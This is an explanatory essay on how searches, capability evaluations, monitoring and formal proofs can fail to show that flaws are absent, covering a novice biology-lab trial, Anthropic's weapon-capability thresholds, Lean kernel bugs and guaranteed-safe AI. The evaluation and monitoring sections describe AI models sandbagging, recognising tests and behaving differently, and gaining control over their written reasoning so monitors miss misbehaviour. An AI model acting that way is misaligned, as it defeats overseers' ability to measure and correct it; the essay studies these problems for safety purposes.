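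Testers can estimate the power of a search by planting flaws. If they hide 100 known bugs in a program and a colleague finds 90, the search has a power of about 0.9 for bugs of that kind. Google DeepMind's team did this on a small scale by putting two old bugs back into copies of Signal's code. The estimate applies to real bugs only if those are no harder to find than the planted ones.

An adversary makes that assumption unsafe. Suppose a chatbot gives away a password in reply to one prompt in a billion. A million random prompts have about a one in a thousand chance of including such a prompt, so if you thought the chatbot had a 50% chance of having this flaw, a clean result would lower your estimate only to 49.97%. Ordinary users might not trigger the flaw for years, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

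Finding nothing is even weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and fully clean their exhaust only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess emissions.

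Suppose that, of the 200 programs, 20 of the 100 flawed ones detect the test and behave well until it is over. The strong search now misses those 20 as well as 8 of the other 80, so a passing program has a 22% chance of being flawed instead of 9%. Further independent searches can catch only the 8, so the chance that a passing program is flawed stays above 20 in 120, or about 17%, however many searches it passes. In practice the tester doesn't know how many flawed programs can detect the test, so she can't calculate how likely a passing program is to be flawed.

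### Ruling out a dangerous capability

AI companies have this difficulty when they want to show that a new AI model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks that require the capability. If it succeeds, it has the capability, at least for those tasks, because one success refutes a claim of inability. If it fails, there are several possible explanations besides inability:

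- The evaluators prompted it badly.
- It lacked suitable tools, time or computing power.
- It refused because of its safety training.
- It deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and it is hard to know when to stop. In one biology test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the company's prices. Human participants in the same test could take two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars in wages. A determined user could spend far more than $50 on the model, so a poor score on that budget doesn't show what it could do on a larger one.

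Developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is the inability argument:

1. To give dangerous help, a model must be able to do a certain task.
2. If this model could do the task, the evaluators would have got it to do so.
3. They tried, and it failed.
4. So the model can't give that help.

This has the same form as Hales's proof that there were never any unicorns, and step 2 is again a claim about power. Evaluators support it by trying many prompts, providing better tools and testing a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse. They can also set an easier task than the real one, since a model that fails the easy task would presumably fail the hard one too. If the model passes, that doesn't prove it is dangerous, but evaluators can no longer use this argument to show that it is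 safe. They then need harder tests, which are slower and rely more on people's judgement.

Evaluators often state what a model can do more firmly than what it can't. In September, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It said without qualification that it believed the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks whose results can be verified, mainly because of a strong performance on one such task and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely.

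Sandbagging is the hardest explanation to exclude, because better prompts and tools don't help if a model is trying to fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Its listed limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes.

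### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but a person can understand a laboratory procedure and still fail to carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested whether AI models help beginners do real laboratory work.

They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic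 sequence. Participants worked with a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

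Hong and colleagues had planned a much more powerful trial. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks proved much harder than that. Given how few people succeeded without AI, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly from 6.6% to 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

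Bayes' rule shows what this does to the result. Suppose someone thought it equally likely before the trial that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect, and that the statistical test gives a false alarm one time in twenty. After learning that there was no significant difference, that person should still think there is about a 40% chance that AI doubles the odds. The corresponding figure for a tripling is 22%. (The AI group's slightly lower success rate counts a little further against a large benefit, which this calculation ignores.)

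Other measurements favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

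The trial is somewhat reassuring because most people in both groups failed even though the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into success in the laboratory.

It is much weaker evidence for an inability argument, which has to cover the most capable users as well as the average beginner. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Someone with more practice might have got more help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

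### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two chemical and biological weapons thresholds that Anthropic uses to sort its AI models. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

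The company has found the higher threshold, CB-2, increasingly hard to judge. It described its assessment of Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than those of earlier models. In September 2026 it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same conclusion about the new model, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

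In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Participants used the model on harmless scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 people who gave an opinion on the virus problem thought it would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed, as did 14 of 16 on the rare-earth problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

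These figures show that the model helps scientists a great deal. The case that it falls short of CB-2 depends on other observations: no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimating how new an idea was.

The teams reported significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. If better software would have raised the feasibility scores, the low scores are weaker evidence of inability. It is also unclear what score would have counted as crossing the threshold, and Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to specify one. Without that score, nobody can work out how likely the exercise was to detect a model that had crossed the threshold.

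Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new AI models, nevertheless agrees with the company's judgement. He regards Mythos 5.2 as a modest improvement, so it was unlikely to have crossed the threshold in the first place. If the chance was 5% before the evaluation, and the evaluation would detect a crossing only half the time, a clean result would still lower the chance to about 2.6%.

He expects that a later model will eventually bring a step change, or that somebody will find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's method would catch this in advance. If the chance of a crossing were 50% before the evaluation, the same clean result would leave it at 33%. So the method may be good enough for a series of small improvements but miss a sudden large one, which is when it matters most.

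Anthropic doesn't rely on the inability argument alone. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Anthropic adds strong biology safeguards to Fable, which is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### Watching an AI system in use

Developers can keep looking for misbehaviour after release by monitoring what their systems do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how they typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning about what to do next. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch its misbehaviour, so monitorability is the power of this continuing search.

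That power seems to be falling. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on AISI's pre-release tests of leading AI models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned of the problem in May.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two indirect measures. As initial training on large amounts of text improves, models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Their control over what their written reasoning contains can also increase with reinforcement learning. OpenAI concedes that neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. It also calls monitorability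 a core pillar of its safety cases.

A clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a system is harder to monitor, even if the system misbehaves no more often. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system misbehaves, a clean record lowers that to 9% when the monitor had a 90% chance of catching misbehaviour, but only to 29% when it had a 60% chance. The record looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to keep testing the monitor by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much it catches. That count will overstate how well the monitor works if the model hides its own misbehaviour better than the developer hides the planted kind.

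## What happened to proved systems in use

Users and testers have found flaws in systems whose developers had proved such flaws absent. In most of these cases, the theorem was true but the system still failed. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in 1988 that no proof can rule out such failures.

### Fetzer's argument and the reply

Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* distinguished two things that people call a program. One is abstract, a list of instructions for an imaginary machine that follows them exactly by definition. Mathematicians can prove theorems about this program. The other is physical, a pattern of charges in memory that makes a particular computer behave in a certain way. What a real computer does depends on its wiring, temperature and age, which people can learn only by observation. So no theorem about the abstract program guarantees how a real computer will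 behave. Arithmetic likewise can't guarantee the volume of a mixture, since a litre of water and a litre of alcohol make slightly less than two litres.

Some verification specialists wrote angrily to the journal to condemn its decision to publish the article. Their better reply was that a proof is worth having even if Fetzer is right, because it narrows the possible sources of a fault from every line of the program to a few assumptions that people can inspect. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, likewise describes the promise of verification as reducing what users must trust to a short list of components.

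Kang and Kim sort these assumptions into four places where risk remains after a proof:

1. The proof checker may accept something that isn't a proof.
2. The logical theory may contradict itself, in which case it proves everything.
3. The specification may not mean what people mean by "safe".
4. The system model may not match the world.

They add that many proofs can share the same checker, theory and definitions, so scrutiny of these benefits every proof. But somebody has to examine how well the proof matches the real world separately for each system, and attackers will be examining this too.

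### The proof checker

Lean's kernel should accept only valid proofs. Kang and Kim point out that this is another claim about every case and that it has no certificate. In the summer of 2026, people and AI models found several inputs that made the kernel accept invalid proofs.

The first of these bugs did little harm. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found it in July with the help of an OpenAI model. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be deceptive.

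A few days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean and Nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but it was invalid. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof could exploit a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time, and that the kernel bug also defeated comparator. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

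Two independent proof checkers protect well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a bug in both. They protect less well against someone who deliberately searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

More fixes followed in August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes another false proof that both the kernel and Nanoda accepted. In a separate bug, the kernel's earlier checks could affect whether it treated two expressions as equal. An OpenAI agent used this bug to build two proofs of a falsehood, but Nanoda rejected both. A third bug was in memory management rather than logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, the count could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. By September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) had reported extra defensive checks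 in the kernel and fixes for three bugs that AI adversarial testing found.

Faults outside Lean's kernel can also make a bogus proof look verified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with Lean's blue check marks beside them. Trail of Bits exploited a fault in the function that extracts part of a text string.

In these cases, unlike the others below, the "theorem" itself could be false. They matter more now that AI systems write most of the proofs, because an unreliable proof writer is harmless only as long as the checker is sound. A proof of a false statement can pass only by exploiting a bug in the checker, so an AI system that searches hard enough for a proof may find a bug instead. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.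 The Lean maintainers ran several checkers on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a precaution of this kind.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, three of them in the verification tools. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even if messages get lost. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The program that read the prover's output stopped at the line reporting no errors, just before the line reporting the crash, so it would report that any program had passed, including one that asserted a falsehood.

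### The logical theory

None of the failures described here comes from a contradiction in the logical theory behind the proofs. Bertrand Russell did find a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901, and Jean-Yves Girard found one in Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, an ancestor of Lean's, soon after Martin-Löf proposed it in 1971. The theories in use today have survived decades of study.

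Users can still introduce a contradiction themselves. Paulson (2018), quoted in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, recalls that a devious user of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL could use an elaborate circular definition to prove that 1 = 0. He didn't consider this a fault in the system because he thought users should take responsibility for their definitions. The SP1 proofs that Gunton examined add four axioms, which carry the same risk because one false axiom can make every statement provable.

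### The specification

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and that an attacker can't impersonate either side. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker could still read the phone's traffic.

The attacker blocks the phone's last message, so the access point resends its own previous message. When the phone receives that message again, it reinstalls the same key and resets a counter. The encryption combines this counter with the key to scramble each packet differently, so after the reset the phone scrambles new packets in the same way as old ones. An attacker who can guess the contents of an old packet can work out the scrambling pattern and use it to read the new packet that was scrambled the same way.

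The theorem was true, and the attacker never learned the key. But the specification didn't require the phone to install each key only once, and the system model didn't include key installation. Some Android phones erased the key from memory after installing it, so when the repeated message arrived, they installed a key made entirely of zeros. The key from the handshake was still secret, as the theorem guaranteed, but the phones were no longer using it. In 2020 Cas Cremers and two colleagues proved the repaired protocol secure, this time with key installation in the system model.

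IronFleet's specification had a similar gap. Its servers carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice, but the specification doesn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that recognises duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't include this property in their definition of correctness. A bank that built its payment system on IronFleet might have assumed that the proof covered duplicate requests.

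SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, runs a program on a simulated RISC-V processor and produces a short certificate that the run was correct. In October 2025, Succinct and the firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 of the processor's instructions against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

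| Number of instructions | State of the proof |
|---|---|
| 51 | complete and correct |
| 1 | true only because its assumptions contradict each other |
| 1 | leaves out the inputs on which the processor goes wrong |
| 4 | unfinished, with the wrong specification |
| 2 | unfinished, with the right specification |
| 3 | no theorem |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying error. One required a cell to hold 0 and the other required it to hold 1, so the theorem covered no cases. The instruction was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once somebody removed the error. The four wrong specifications described loading one byte of memory, but the instructions load two or four.

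SP1 had a bug in one instruction. The instruction should add two numbers, set the last bit of the sum to 0, and jump to the resulting address, but SP1 left the last bit unchanged. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover odd sums, and the program that produces the certificates crashed on them. The verifiers aimed to prove only that SP1 never certifies a wrong run, and the bug doesn't contradict that claim, but it could let someone shut the service down. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

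Every finished theorem about SP1 was true, but the announcement that the firms had verified all 62 instructions was not.

### The match between system model and world

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers on randomly generated programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

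Eight bugs were found in CompCert, but its theorem was still true. Six were in the front end, which reads the source text and which the proof didn't cover. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. CompCert's version evaluated this as false because CompCert had treated −1 as an unsigned number, and therefore as a very large one. The other two bugs came from an incomplete system model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768. The model left out this limit, and CompCert wrote −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty software resulted.

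Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in the optimising stage of the compiler GCC and 75 in that of LLVM. They found none in that stage of CompCert, where it had been proved correct. By early 2011 they had spent about six processor-years testing the development version of CompCert without finding any wrong code. This is strong evidence that such bugs were absent, because the same search had found so many in other compilers. Later random tests made CompCert stop with internal errors, according to a comment, evidently from its developers, under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. That is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the programs that CompCert succeeds in compiling.

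Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were of this kind too. They were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk:

- Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the program sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi deleted the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.
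- A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A function generated from proved code ran out of stack, the memory that a program uses to keep track of unfinished steps. The proof hadn't considered how much stack the function needed.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. These rules are hard to get right, and a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs contained 12 protocol errors.

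Sometimes a proof covers a program's design but not its code. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved in 2025 that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. The proof was about a system model of the design, which programmers then implemented in C++. Around the same time, colleagues changed what reading an account's balance meant, and the C++ code didn't allow for the change. A computer on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The company fixed the bug long before the main network launched, and later proved that the C++ function matches the system model.

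Even a proof about the program itself depends on the software beneath it. AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes having Claude attack the library with the theorems removed, so that Claude wouldn't know about them. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes also crashed the archive reader, a part of the library that nobody had proved anything about.

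The mismatch can be much smaller with neural networks. Verification tools often treat a network's weights and inputs as exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A program that adds 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. Software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so their totals can differ.

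In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find counterexamples to certified claims about image-sorting networks. The tool that certified the claims was supposed to prove exactly which images keep their label under small changes. They searched for images at the very edge of what the tool would certify, and then for permitted changes whose rounding errors made the network give another label. A certificate of this type can be true of the network computed in exact arithmetic but false of the one that runs. It can also be false of both, because the tool rounds its own calculations, and then the tool is also at fault. To prevent both errors, a tool has to allow for every rounding error in its own arithmetic and in the software that runs the network.

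Kang and Kim also put the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in this category, although OpenAI had only tested its agents' isolation, not proved it, and the tests had not fully modelled the real environment.

### Fetzer and his critics against the record

Fetzer was right that a true theorem doesn't guarantee a working machine. But his reason, that physical machines are subject to causes no proof can cover, explains few of these failures. No chip overheated or wore out. Programmers left a step out of a system model, assumed the wrong kind of network or copied an extra line, and someone could have found each mistake on paper. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, are closer to what he had in mind. They let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing, and a system model that records only the values in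 memory omits those differences.

The reply to Fetzer better predicts where the flaws were. All 16 bugs in the three distributed systems were in the specifications, the tools and the connecting layer, and these components typically had only a few hundred lines of code. But the reply depends on somebody inspecting the assumptions. The gap in the Wi-Fi proof went unnoticed for 12 years. SP1's announcement went out even though a comment in the source code, directly above the assumption about the jump address, said that the assumption still needed a proof.

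People also can't inspect an assumption they don't know they have made, such as that Verdi would never run out of stack. Tests can expose such assumptions because they run on the real system, including whatever the system model leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the specifications, tools and connecting layers, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs but missed the stack overflow.

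### Why these cases give no failure rate

These few failures don't show how often proved systems fail. To work that out, we would need to know how many have failed, how many exist, and how heavily people have used them. The cases here may overstate the problem, because a bug in a proved system is surprising and therefore more likely to be reported, or understate it, because many proved systems are prototypes with hardly any users to run into their bugs.

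Fonseca and colleagues collected 555 reported bugs in the four systems without proofs and 16 in the three with proofs, but they warn against comparing the totals. The systems without proofs are much larger products with far more users, and the researchers took the 555 bugs from existing reports but searched for the 16 themselves. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, asked instead which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The compiler tests come closest to answering this, because Yang and colleagues tested every compiler the same way. But they counted only bugs that random C programs can trigger, and they didn't compare the resources used to build each compiler.

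Older failures are also a poor guide to new proofs, because the cost of a proof used to limit who wrote one and why.

### Specifications that nobody has read

Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. When people heard that seL4 was verified, they assumed the theorem was worth proving, since nobody would spend 20 person-years and risk their reputation on a triviality. Other researchers also reviewed the work and built on it. People can now have an AI agent prove a trivial theorem with little effort, and the software is still called "formally verified".

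Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call the common complaint about such work half right. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that does formal verification for clients, and they accept that AI models find real bugs by translating code into formal statements. But if the same AI model writes the system model, the specification and the proof, and people review only whether the proof passes, nobody knows what it has established. They give two examples:

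- Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. It produced essentially the description in the appendix of the paper that introduced the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.
- Another AI model had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false step becomes provable, just like the SP1 theorem with the contradictory assumptions.

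The cited studies suggest that such errors are common. In one, leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems that scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the systems' code. In another, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

AI can also help people read specifications. Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks had an agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable, and the agent found SP1's contradictory ones. Category Labs gave Claude the C++ code that had crashed its test network, along with the design document, and Claude repeatedly missed the bug. Claude found the bug when the company gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample. Such reviews also need checking, because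 in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that other AI models had written.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to list instead which properties they have proved about which program, and what they are trusting. He credits Anthropic's announcement about the 123 libraries and Google DeepMind's about Signal with doing this. He also doubts that every kind of software can be specified. A database can have a precise definition of correctness, but a user interface depends on taste and on what its users want, so he considers trying to specify one hopeless.

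## The dispute over proving general-purpose AI safe

A general-purpose AI system is even harder to specify than a user interface, because it may write software, give medical advice and negotiate contracts. Nobody has proved such a system safe, and specialists disagree about whether anyone could.

### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can check a proof with a simple program, so they don't have to trust the system that wrote it.

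Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that acts only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for people, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would also require proofs before operating. They compare this to the way governments approve medicines, but drug companies support their claims with trials, and regulators don't require mathematical proof.

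Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its usual name and form. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests can't support strong enough claims. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car's million safe miles stop being good evidence if other drivers learn to cut in front of it. Above some level of risk, they want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts:

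- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI model can remain a black box, since the verifier may examine only its output. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an understandable world model may be much easier to build than an understandable AI model. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They add that researchers can find out only by trying, and that the answer may vary by field.

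### A controller for a power grid

A much simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. The grid should run at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency drops when people use more power than the generators supply. Suppose an AI model controls batteries that can raise or lower the frequency once a second.

- **Specification:** the frequency never leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz.
- **World model:** each second, the batteries change the frequency by the amount the AI model chooses, up to 0.25 Hz. Everything else, such as kettles, clouds and broken generators, changes it by at most 0.1 Hz in either direction.
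- **Verifier:** a small program approves a command only if the current frequency plus the batteries' change lies between 49.6 and 50.4 Hz. If it doesn't, a backup controller takes over for that second and halves the distance to 50 Hz.

At 49.6 Hz, for example, the verifier would reject a command to lower the frequency by 0.05 Hz, and the backup would raise it to 49.8 Hz. An approved command leaves a margin of at least 0.1 Hz on each side, and everything else can shift the frequency by at most that much. The backup leaves a larger margin because it starts at most 0.5 Hz from the target and so ends at most 0.25 Hz from it. The frequency therefore stays within the limits whatever the AI model proposes, for the same reason that the shielded robot never ran out of charge.

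This world model allows every pattern of demand within the 0.1 Hz limit, rather than predicting when people will boil their kettles, and the proof covers all of those patterns. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way in general, because they doubt that anyone can build a simulation of people that is both accurate and understandable.

Engineers could instead certify the controller once, before they install it. One tool for this is a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far a system is from where it should be and that falls at every step. For the backup controller, the distance from 50 Hz is such a function if nothing else disturbs the grid, because that distance halves every second. Nobody could write one by hand for a neural network that runs a whole grid, but AI can train a second network to serve as the function, as Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded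 AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme. Checking that the function works takes far less work than finding it. Competitors in the neural network verification contest have settled similar claims about controllers with learned invariants, though those networks were far smaller than the contest's image classifiers.

Either guarantee depends on the 0.1 Hz limit. Suppose the chance that the world breaks that limit is at most ε in any one second. Dalrymple and colleagues give the consequence: a specification proved for n steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least

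(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day, but close to zero for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for one hour is 99.6%. But renewing the approval every hour helps only if somebody also checks or improves the world model.

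### Defining harm

The grid's specification fits on one line because engineers already agree that frequency matters, but it is incomplete. If the controller could also disconnect customers, it could keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital. Engineers can add a rule protecting hospitals, but critics doubt that anyone can list every such rule for a system that does many kinds of work.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world that no formula contains. Developers could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to determine what an AI model believes. People also disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it,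 a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a company measures harm by counting complaints, its chatbot can improve the score by persuading customers not to complain.

They offer several ways around this. Engineers can specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian, but a rule against hitting things can refer to positions and distances. Engineers can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, which also excludes some harmless behaviour. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing, although somebody still has to define the harmful outcomes.

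Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even an unlimited amount of most such data would fit several sets of preferences, and that people usually can't interpret the learned specification. They hope AI will help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results.

Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that nearly every approach to AI safety has to state what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. That is fair, but an error in that statement does less harm to a developer who relies on testing and monitoring, because that developer hasn't promised a guarantee. Their other replies work well for cars, grids and software, where people can describe the bad outcome in physical or digital terms, but none of them provides a specification for open-ended conversation. The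 top level of their scale is a specification that "completely encodes all things that humans might want", and they give no method for writing one.

### Modelling people and biology

Critics also doubt that world models can be accurate enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was not convinced that provably safe AGI was feasible. He pointed out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and he suspected that any design with such a proof would need an impossible amount of computing power. The paper also suggests that people probably can't prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems.

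The proofs about Signal's code and 123 other libraries are evidence against that last intuition for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about physics by arguing that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid moving a system outside those conditions. They accept that working from physical laws would take an immense amount of computation, and propose building world models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

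Biology is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, so biologists have to learn them from experiments. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesisers, engineers could prove without any biology that a machine refuses every sequence on a list. But to prove that it refuses every sequence that could harm people, they would need a world model that covers sequences nobody has ever made.

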